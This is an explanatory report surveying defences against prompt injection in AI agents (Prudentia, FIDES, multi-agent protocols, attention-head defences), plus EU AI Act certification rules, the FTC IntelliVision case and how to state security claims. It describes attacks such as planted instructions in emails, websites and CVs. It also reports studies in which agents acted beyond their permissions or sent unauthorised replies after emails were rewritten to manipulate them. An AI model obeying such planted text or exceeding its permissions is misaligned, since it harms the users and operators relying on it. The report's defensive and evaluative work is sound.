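They compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks for approval before every action with consequences. The second is the same agent with labels added, so it asks only when the rules do not clear the action. FIDES, an earlier design, also hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model opens it. Prudentia, their own design, gives the planning model the rules so that it can take them into account.

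| Model | Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Basic with labels | 72.2% | 38.4% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
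| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more tasks than the basic agent and needed about a seventh of the approvals. With GPT-4o, its completion rate was almost 11 points lower than the basic agent's when approvals were unlimited, so the paper's claim that Prudentia increases autonomy without reducing utility does not hold for every model.

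People who see too many approval requests start to accept them without reading, so the number of requests affects security as well as convenience. But Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. Endorsing an email that lists ten jobs replaces ten approvals with one, but the agent then treats the email as trusted. If the user overlooked an instruction that an attacker planted in the email, the rules no longer stop the agent from following it.

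Hiding untrusted text can also help an agent finish its work during an attack. Kolluri and colleagues tested this on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites containing planted instructions. With o4-mini, the basic agent completed 36.1% of its tasks on a copy of Reddit, and Prudentia completed 63.9% without any approvals. The planted text often confused the basic agent, while Prudentia's planning model never saw it. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent did not need to read what other people had written.

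### Agents that give each other instructions

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that sends jobs to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a group can lack control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has the property. A specialist treats the coordinator's request as trusted, just as the coordinator treats the user's. If that request includes material from an untrusted source, the material can influence the specialist's plan.

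This gap provably exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, given mild assumptions about what users can ask for. The proof shows only that at least one request exposes the gap. The proposed remedy is a joint protocol that sends instructions and data separately. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keep their labels as they pass from one agent to another.

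The researchers adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacked cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without a defence, 0.2% with each agent secured separately and 0.0% with the joint protocol. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 cases, all of which used the gap between agents. Because the attacks were fixed, this rate does not show how dangerous the gap is. The undefended average also depends on which models were tested, since the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than real immunity.

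Securing the individual agents caused most of the loss in utility. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the joint protocol lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The protocol's guarantee covers hierarchies in which each agent has only one superior. Groups whose members talk freely or share a memory would need a new proof.

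### When a false claim looks like a true one

A fixed plan blocks some actions that the user would have wanted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignores everything in the email will disregard the approval even when it is genuine.

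Their theorem compares two situations that look exactly the same to the agent. In one, paying the refund is right. In the other, an attacker has produced the same evidence and paying is wrong. The agent has no basis for treating them differently, so it pays with the same probability p in both:

chance of paying the attacker + chance of blocking the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

If an attack and a legitimate request give an agent the same evidence, its chance of error must be 50% or more on at least one of them. An agent that always decides the same way on the same evidence will be wrong every time on one of the two. This applies to CaMeL, which never takes an action outside its plan and so blocks every attack that requires one, along with every legitimate request that does.

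The sum differs from an overall error rate, which also depends on how common each situation is. An agent that always pays makes few errors when false requests are rare, but one that always blocks may still be better if a false payment costs enough.

The theorem applies only when the two situations look the same to the agent given everything available to it, including its memory, past messages and the results of any checks. If the agent can consult a reliable record of approvals, the situations differ and the theorem no longer applies. Even an imperfect check helps. Suppose a check exposes 90% of false approvals and never rejects a genuine one. If the agent pays whenever the check finds nothing wrong, its chance of paying an attacker is 0.1 and its chance of blocking a genuine request is 0, so the two add up to 0.1 instead of 1. The theorem still applies to the 10% of false approvals that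 pass the check.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. They argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations while each check covers only some of them, and they expect the problem to grow as agents become more independent. The forecast is plausible, but the theorem does not establish the "always" in the paper's title.

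One experiment shows that better information can help agents stay within their permissions. Each agent had permission for one kind of task and then received a request outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier messages to learn from, but only 7.0% after it had seen examples of legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro improved less, from 32.2% to 24.2%. With the examples, the models still carried out well over 90% of permitted requests.

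Another experiment tested an email assistant that had no way to check claims about its permissions. The user had not authorised it to send anything. Ordinary emails claiming that it had permission made it send a reply in 0.67% of cases. When another model rewrote the emails after each failure, the assistant eventually sent a reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

### Defences without a proof

Some designers give up the proven limit to keep more utility. Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent lets one model read everything and pass short hints to a second model that can act. With hints of at most 100 characters, it fixed 62.5% of the SWE-bench faults, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent. No standard attack succeeded, but attacks designed specifically against it succeeded in 11 of 232 cases. On AgentDojo, average utility hardly changed, but utility on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

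Other defences change the model itself. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, adjust a language model's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each earlier piece of text influences what the model writes next. Their method learns how far each head should favour trusted text over untrusted text. They compared it with SecAlign, which trains the model on examples to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. The results below are for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

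| Benchmark | Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Utility without attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Utility under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Utility without attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Utility under attack | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| AgentDyn | Attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
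| WASP | Utility without attack | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |

When agents were not under attack, Heads of Security raised their utility by 4.8 points on AgentDojo but lowered it by 15.4 on AgentDyn, a benchmark that tests agents in changing environments. SecAlign raised utility on both benchmarks but lowered it slightly on WASP. Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks, such as installing software, require an agent to follow instructions from outside sources, which may explain part of the loss on AgentDyn.

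SecAlign's advantage disappears on some other tests. When a prompt included one worked example before a school maths problem, the undefended model solved 93.7% of the problems, Heads of Security 93.2% and SecAlign only 2.0%. SecAlign often answered the example instead of the question. An attack trained to break the defence succeeded 82% of the time against SecAlign and at most 1% of the time against Heads of Security.

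A model that obeys fewer planted instructions may also report fewer of them. Shilov and colleagues asked a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for email summaries that flagged any suspicious content. Heads of Security cut the share of emails in which the model obeyed the planted instruction from 0.86% to 0.37%, but the share it flagged also fell, from 11.03% to 3.11%. An operator who relied on those warnings would learn of even fewer attacks.

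## What a cybersecurity certificate covers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. A company can use a cybersecurity certificate as evidence that its system meets the cybersecurity requirement, but not the accuracy or robustness requirements. The certificate is a conformity certificate, not a mathematical proof about a model.

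### Three requirements in one article

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum figure for any of the three and covers them in separate paragraphs (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The examples in the table are for a tool that ranks job applications.

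| Paragraph | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 15(3), accuracy | Declare the level of accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use | State how often the tool's shortlist agrees with experienced recruiters |
| 15(4), robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Cope with a badly scanned CV or a database failure |
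| 15(5), cybersecurity | Make the system resilient to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Resist hidden text in a CV that tells the model to rank it first |

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under paragraph 5, it must take measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. Paragraph 4 mainly covers failures that happen without an attacker, and lists backup systems as one possible remedy. It also covers feedback loops. For example, a ranking tool that keeps learning from the applicants it has already ranked highly could become more and more biased towards similar people.

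### Robustness in law and in research

Most of the research on attacks and proofs described so far uses "robustness" for something that the Act puts under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that adversarial robustness corresponds to cybersecurity in the Act, while non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noise or pictures from a new X-ray machine, corresponds to what the Act calls robustness.

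A test with AutoAttack gives little evidence of whether a provider has met the robustness requirement, because among ImageNet models, resistance to attack had almost no relation to how well they handled new photographs. A provider also cannot show that its system resists an attacker by showing that it copes with noisy data.

Earlier EU documents did not make this split, which Nolte and colleagues trace through the Act's history. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper still grouped it with robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 still uses the older grouping, so the Act is inconsistent.

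The AI Act also defines cybersecurity differently from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created the system of EU cybersecurity certificates. The 2019 law covers both accidental and deliberate threats to computer systems, so a certificate might cover protection against accidental data loss, which the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness. Nolte and colleagues warn that this makes it unclear which definition applies when a company uses such a certificate to show that it complies with the AI Act.

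### How much resilience, and measured how

The Act also seems to set different standards for the two kinds of resilience. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness requirement is stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what attackers do. Under either standard, providers may take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain.

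Article 15 does not define accuracy either, and leaves the provider to choose a metric. This choice also affects how robust a system appears, because testers often measure robustness as the fall in accuracy when conditions get worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, and a tool shortlists 100 people, of whom 60 are suitable. It has rejected 40 suitable applicants and accepted 40 unsuitable ones, so 92% of its decisions are correct. When the CVs are badly scanned, only 40 of the 100 people it shortlists are suitable, so 88% of its decisions are correct. The provider could report a loss of four percentage points, even though the share of suitable applicants that the tool finds has fallen by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

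Nolte and colleagues want official standards and guidelines to cover how providers should choose a metric, particularly one they also use to assess robustness. They note that the Act's documentation rules call for accuracy figures both overall and for the specific groups on which a system will be used.

Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A system also includes a user interface, databases and software that prepares the inputs. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. A proof about a classifier and a penetration test of the website through which people use it would therefore each be only part of the evidence.

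Paragraph 5 has its own rules for weaknesses specific to AI, but it can also be hard to say which weaknesses those are. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining the AI model replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. A hidden instruction in a CV is specific to AI by this test, because a fixed rule that counts years of experience would ignore it. A stolen administrator password would still be a weakness, so it is not specific to AI. Hidden keywords are less clear, since they could also fool a simple rule that counts keywords. Even if they are not specific to AI, the general duty to resist attacks would still apply.

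### What the law presumes

A provider normally has to show in its technical documentation that a system meets each requirement. A presumption of conformity makes this easier. If the provider has a recognised certificate or has followed a recognised standard, authorities assume that the system meets the relevant requirements unless there is evidence that it does not.

Under Article 42(2), as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* page, a cybersecurity certificate creates a presumption of compliance only with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, and only "in so far as" the certificate covers them. The certificate must come from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act whose references have appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Where a scheme allows manufacturers to check their own products and issue statements of conformity, those statements create the same presumption. If a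 scheme tests access controls and encryption but not adversarial examples, its certificate creates no presumption about adversarial examples.

The recital explaining this rule, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* page, leaves the robustness and accuracy requirements unchanged and keeps the cybersecurity schemes voluntary. Recitals are not strictly binding, although Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight. The conclusion hardly depends on the recital, because Article 42(2) itself mentions only cybersecurity. This wording also makes the two definitions less of a problem, because even a certificate that covers accidental faults creates no presumption about robustness. A provider could still include the test results in its documentation.

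Article 42 contains a separate presumption that a system meets Article 10(4), which requires data to suit the setting where people will use the system. The presumption applies if the provider has trained and tested the system on data that reflect that setting, whether or not the system has a cybersecurity certificate.

### How an authority can rebut the presumption

The Act has no special procedure for rebutting a presumption. A challenge to one would normally arise when a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on sale, investigates a system. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it against the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

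Suppose an authority submits 50 weak applications with hidden instructions and a certified tool puts 45 of them at the top of its list. If the certificate covers attacks of this kind, the test is evidence against the presumption. If it doesn't, the presumption doesn't apply, and the provider has to show from its own documentation that its measures were appropriate. An authority might also find that the provider now sells a different version from the one the assessor examined.

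Under Article 82, an authority can demand measures against a system that meets every requirement if it finds that the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests.

### The parallel rule in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) offers a second route. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule is also "without prejudice to the requirements relating to accuracy and robustness", according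 to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that added the same rule in a new Article 42(3). According to recital 19 of the Omnibus, the amendment is meant to make the existing rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact, and the rule applies only to requirements that the declaration of conformity covers. The new paragraph looks broader than Article 42(2) because it lacks the words "in so far as" and doesn't mention accuracy or robustness, but it refers back to the conditions in Article 12.

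The new paragraph also uses "deemed" where Article 42(2) uses "presumed". Lawyers often read "deemed" as leaving less room for contrary evidence. An authority could still argue that the rule does not apply because the product fails one of the conditions.

Providers that offer a service only through a website generally cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies sell as a product, along with the remote processing that the product needs to work.

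### The target of evaluation

To find out what a certificate covers, a buyer has to read more than its title. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, makes this explicit. An evaluation under Common Criteria starts with a document called the security target, which describes:

- the target of evaluation, meaning the exact hardware and software that the evaluators examine, with version numbers and settings;
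- the threats that the product is supposed to counter;
- the assumptions about its surroundings, for example that administrators are trustworthy;
- the security functions that the evaluators check, and how thoroughly they check them.

The target of evaluation can be smaller than the product. A company might sell a ranking tool with a login system, a database and a language model, but define the target as only the login system and the database. The certificate would then be accurate but would not cover the model. A company could include the model and list adversarial examples among the threats, but the evaluators would then need a method for testing the model against them, with assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. The security target therefore serves much the same purpose as the threat model in a research paper.

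In 2024 the Commission adopted EUCC, the EU's own scheme based on Common Criteria, as the first scheme under the Cybersecurity Act. Manufacturers cannot certify their own products under EUCC, and certificates last at most five years. EUCC covers digital products in general, and no EU scheme specifically for AI systems is known to have followed by the end of 2026. For now, Article 42(2) can help with the conventional parts of an AI system's security, but its value for adversarial examples depends on whether the security target includes them.

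### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct problems. A certification body checks whether the organisation does these things within the scope named on the certificate, which may be one department or a set of activities.

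The standard sets no minimum accuracy or resistance to attack for a product. An auditor may check that the company has a process for testing its models, and may look at some of the results, but the certificate does not guarantee those results. A certified company can still sell an inaccurate product, even if its own tests have documented the inaccuracy.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity under Article 42(2) either, because it does not come from an EU cybersecurity scheme. It also does not cover the AI Act's rules on management. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and BSI (2026), the British standards body, said in a July 2026 webinar that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, do not match those obligations as written.

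### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. It gives delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as reasons compliance had become harder than expected. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

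| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 42, including the new paragraph on the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 and the other main duties, for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 and the other main duties, for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

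The law therefore contains presumptions about requirements that no provider has to meet yet. For recruitment tools, Article 15 will start to apply nine days before Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, so providers who planned to use Article 12 may face a short period of uncertainty.

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested from the European standards bodies to support a law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the AI Act and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal only if the two match. Providers who follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity. The Commission's request for AI standards limits this presumption to the requirements that a standard covers, as Article 42(2) does for certificates.

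By the end of 2026, one harmonised standard had entered into force under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 14 October. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It therefore covers how the provider organises its work and creates no presumption that the resulting system is accurate, robust or secure.

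CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from May on the cybersecurity of AI systems, supports only Article 15(5). It has sections on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running tests, stating what the attacker knows, and deciding what counts as a pass. iTeh's *prEN 18282* page gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard could give a presumption of conformity well before December 2027, but drafts can change and deadlines for AI standards have slipped before.

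In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act that would speed up the preparation of new schemes and allow organisations to certify their overall security. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certificate of overall security would describe the organisation rather than a particular AI system. Article 42(2) still refers to the 2019 Act, so only certificates under that Act count for now.

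### A certified tool for screening job applications

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling version 2.4 of a tool that ranks job applications. The tool uses a language model to give every applicant a score from 0 to 100. The company has an EUCC certificate whose target of evaluation consists of the login system, the stored applications and the update mechanism. Recruitment is one of the areas in Annex III, so the tool has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

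| Requirement | What the certificate contributes | What the company must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Access, storage and updates, Article 15(5) | A presumption of conformity, as far as the evaluation covered them | That customers receive the certified version and settings |
| Adversarial examples, Article 15(5) | Nothing, because the model was outside the target | Appropriate measures against hidden text and similar attacks |
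| Accuracy, Article 15(1) and (3) | Nothing | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared with its metrics in the instructions |
| Robustness, Article 15(4) | Nothing | Resilience to bad scans, unusual CV formats, software faults and, if the tool keeps learning, feedback loops |
| Data governance, Article 10 | Nothing | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, and checks for bias |
| Human oversight, Article 14 | Nothing | That recruiters can understand the tool's limits and overrule its scores |

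The company also needs a risk management system, technical documentation and records of the tool's operation. Recital 66 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) lists these requirements alongside accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 43 lets providers of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside assessor, then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. If the tool also has a security certificate, independent experts have examined its login system, storage and updates, but the provider itself has vouched for how it ranks candidates. A buyer who sees both the certificate and the CE mark might wrongly assume that independent experts examined the whole product.

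If the company had started selling the tool before 2 December 2027, it might not have had to meet these requirements. The Act applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. An employer in 2028 could therefore choose between two tools with identical security certificates, only one of which must come with a declared level of accuracy.

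## How to word a claim: the case against IntelliVision

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, accused the software company IntelliVision of making claims about its face recognition software that it could not support. The company had described the software as among the most accurate on the market, free of racial and gender bias, and impossible to fool with a photograph. The FTC treated these as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

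### What IntelliVision claimed and what it could show

IntelliVision's former parent company sold a home security system and a smart-home touch panel that used the software. Residents scanned their faces to get access, so a mistake could shut out a resident or let a burglar control the alarm. The table compares the main allegations in the FTC's *Complaint* with the evidence each claim would have needed. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests face-recognition algorithms and publishes the results.

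| Claim | What the FTC alleged | Evidence the claim needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | More than 100 algorithms did better on one of NIST's main error rates | Error rates for competing products on the same pictures |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | No supporting tests, and NIST results that differed by sex and region of birth | Error rates for each group, with enough people in each |
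| The system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Some tests, but not enough for a claim without exceptions | Many attempts to fool it with different photos, videos and screens |
| Training on millions of faces | Pictures of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies | A count of the different people in the training data |

Face-recognition software can turn away the right person (a false non-match) or accept the wrong one (a false match). Engineers set how similar two faces must look before the software accepts them, and a stricter setting reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. At a strict setting, a door lock might turn away one resident in 50 and admit one stranger in 100,000. At a lax setting, it might turn away one resident in 500 and admit one stranger in 1,000. A seller who quoted one in 500 and one in 100,000 together would be claiming accuracy that the lock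 doesn't reach at either setting. A claim about accuracy therefore needs both error rates at the same setting, and a claim to be among the best also needs those figures for competitors.

IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so a suitable comparison existed. It contradicted the advertising.

An average error rate cannot support a claim about bias. If a lock wrongly rejects 45 of 9,000 attempts by one group and 50 of 1,000 by another, its overall error rate is 0.95%, but it rejects the smaller group ten times as often. Equal error rates across groups would not show that the lock is accurate either, because a lock that wrongly rejected a fifth of residents in every group would also have equal error rates.

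Accurate face recognition doesn't prevent spoofing. If a burglar holds up a photograph of a resident, software that correctly recognises the resident's face will open the door. The lock also needs liveness detection, which checks that the face belongs to a living person. Testers have to count how often they can fool the lock with a spoof and how often it rejects living residents, because a lock that never opened would pass the first test. The FTC added that IntelliVision had not checked how its anti-spoofing technology performed for different groups of people.

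The size of the training data proves none of these things. Ten altered copies of each of 100,000 people's faces would make a million pictures, but of only 100,000 different people. Even a true figure in the millions would describe only how engineers built the software, so a buyer would still need tests to learn how often it fails.

### A word with several meanings

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's accuracy and training claims were false or misleading. It alleged more broadly that the claims about bias and spoofing were either false or misleading, or made without evidence. A company can therefore break the law by making a claim without evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Ensor (2024) explains in an FTC blog post about the case, *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?*, that testing a product after advertising it is not enough.

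Commissioner Andrew Ferguson explained his vote on the bias charge in a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). He did not accept that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group. People might instead judge bias by the developer's intentions or by how carefully the developer tried to avoid disparities. But because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", he thought it needed evidence that its software was unbiased in every reasonable sense, including having equal error rates, which it did not have.

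"Robust" has the same problem. A researcher may take it to mean that a classifier resists adversarial examples, a lawyer who knows the EU AI Act may think of resistance to faults and errors, and a customer may just expect a product that works well. By Ferguson's reasoning, a seller who leaves the word undefined would need evidence for each meaning a reasonable customer might have in mind, which is much more work than defining it.

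### What the order requires

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision must not misrepresent how accurate its face recognition is, how well it works for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it detects spoofing. The company may claim that the technology is effective, accurate, unbiased or able to detect spoofing only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must run the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept.

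IntelliVision must also record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number and source of the pictures, the number of different people in them, and any changes made to the pictures. The records must include information that contradicts the results or calls them into question, so the company cannot run ten tests and keep a record of only the best one.

The order sets no minimum accuracy. IntelliVision may sell software that makes many mistakes, as long as it doesn't mislead customers about them. The order includes no fine for the earlier claims, but each future violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

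The FTC approved the final order on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias*. The vote was five to none, and the FTC had received no public comments. The order normally lasts 20 years. It binds IntelliVision and those acting with it, while other sellers remain subject to the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices.

### How far a test result reaches

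Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test result. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can judge a test's validity without knowing what claim the test is meant to support. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a model can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

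Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which is an abstract quality. Accuracy under AutoAttack at a stated radius is a criterion, while security is a construct, so anyone who infers security from that accuracy has to explain why the accuracy indicates security. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

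They name five kinds of validity, which lead to different questions about a test of the door lock:

- Content validity: did the testers try all the relevant kinds of photo and video?
- Criterion validity: do the results predict how often real intruders succeed, or agree with an established test?
- Construct validity: does the lock detect living faces, or only the glare from the particular phone screens in the test?
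- External validity: would the results hold at night, or with another camera?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people rely on the result, for instance by no longer setting a second lock?

A test that falls short on some of these questions can still support a narrower claim. If testers used only printed photographs in daylight, the seller can report how the lock did under those conditions. The framework has no formula for deciding when the evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of an example subjective. The framework is still useful for finding where a claim goes beyond its test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, reduces it to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

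Many published tests leave these questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

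Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they want more clarity when people treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original ones appeared in their training data.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, testers might develop a set of jailbreak prompts on one model and then run the same set against both. The second model may look safer only because nobody has looked for its weaknesses.

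### Ten things to state

Current official guidance covers part of what a security claim needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft advises evaluators to state their objective, quantify uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising.

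Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, and ExecutiveGov notes that the two need different calculations. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 90%. If the 200 are a random sample of a larger set, its accuracy on the whole set could easily be four points higher or lower.

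This guidance is mainly about benchmarks that run automatically, whereas an attacker may change methods after each failure. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, leaves adversarial testing by "red teams" out of its scope. A form for security claims therefore has to combine advice on benchmarks with the threat models that security researchers use. The following ten fields do this:

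| Field | What to state | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The quality measured, and what counts as a failure | Taking "robust" to mean "accurate" |
| System version | The model, software, settings and any filters | Relying on results for a different product |
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows and can change | Expecting protection against every attacker |
| Attack effort | The methods, attempts, hours and computing, and whether attackers could learn from failures | Mistaking a brief search for a thorough one |
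| Test data | The source and number of inputs, how testers chose them, and whether the developer could have trained on them | Expecting the same result on unfamiliar inputs |
| Metric with uncertainty | The result as a count and a percentage, with an interval | Treating a small sample as precise |
| Baseline | The same measurement for an undefended system, an earlier version or a competitor | Crediting the defence with what the system already did |
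| Cost | Lost accuracy, wrongly refused requests, delay and computing | Buying protection that makes the product useless |
| Date | When the tests took place | Overlooking attacks invented since |
| Not tested | The attacks, users and conditions left out that matter most | Assuming that an unmentioned attack fails |

Most papers on defended image classifiers compare a new classifier only with earlier defended ones and not with a standard model, which would be a useful baseline. Test data also matter, because developers can improve a score by preparing for the test. In July 2026 NIST started a programme to address this by testing models on data it keeps out of their training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

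### "Certified robust"

This phrase leaves out the distance, the radius and the accuracy, and a buyer may not even know whether "certified" refers to a proof or to an assessor's document. The figures for the smoothed ImageNet classifier described earlier are enough for a complete claim:

> In 2019, researchers tested a smoothed image classifier with a noise level of 0.25 on 500 ImageNet photographs. For 49% of them (95% interval: 45% to 53%), it gave the correct label and had a mathematical proof that no change within an l2 distance of 0.5 would alter that label. The proof applies even if the attacker knows the whole model. Each proof had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The classifier labelled 67% of the unaltered photographs correctly, while a standard ResNet-50 labels about 76% of the full test set correctly. Each proof took 100,000 runs of the network and 110 seconds on one graphics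 card. The result does not cover larger changes, rotation or photographs from other sources.

The attack-effort field has no number because a proof doesn't depend on how long an attacker searches. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction. With 500 photographs and a result of 49%, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 500), or about 2.2 points.

### "No jailbreak found"

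Someone who tried only three prompts could truthfully write this sentence. Anthropic's statement that no attack got detailed answers to all eight target queries is more informative, because it defines a successful attack. A reader also needs to know how many attempts failed.

Suppose testers draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection of known jailbreaks and none of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

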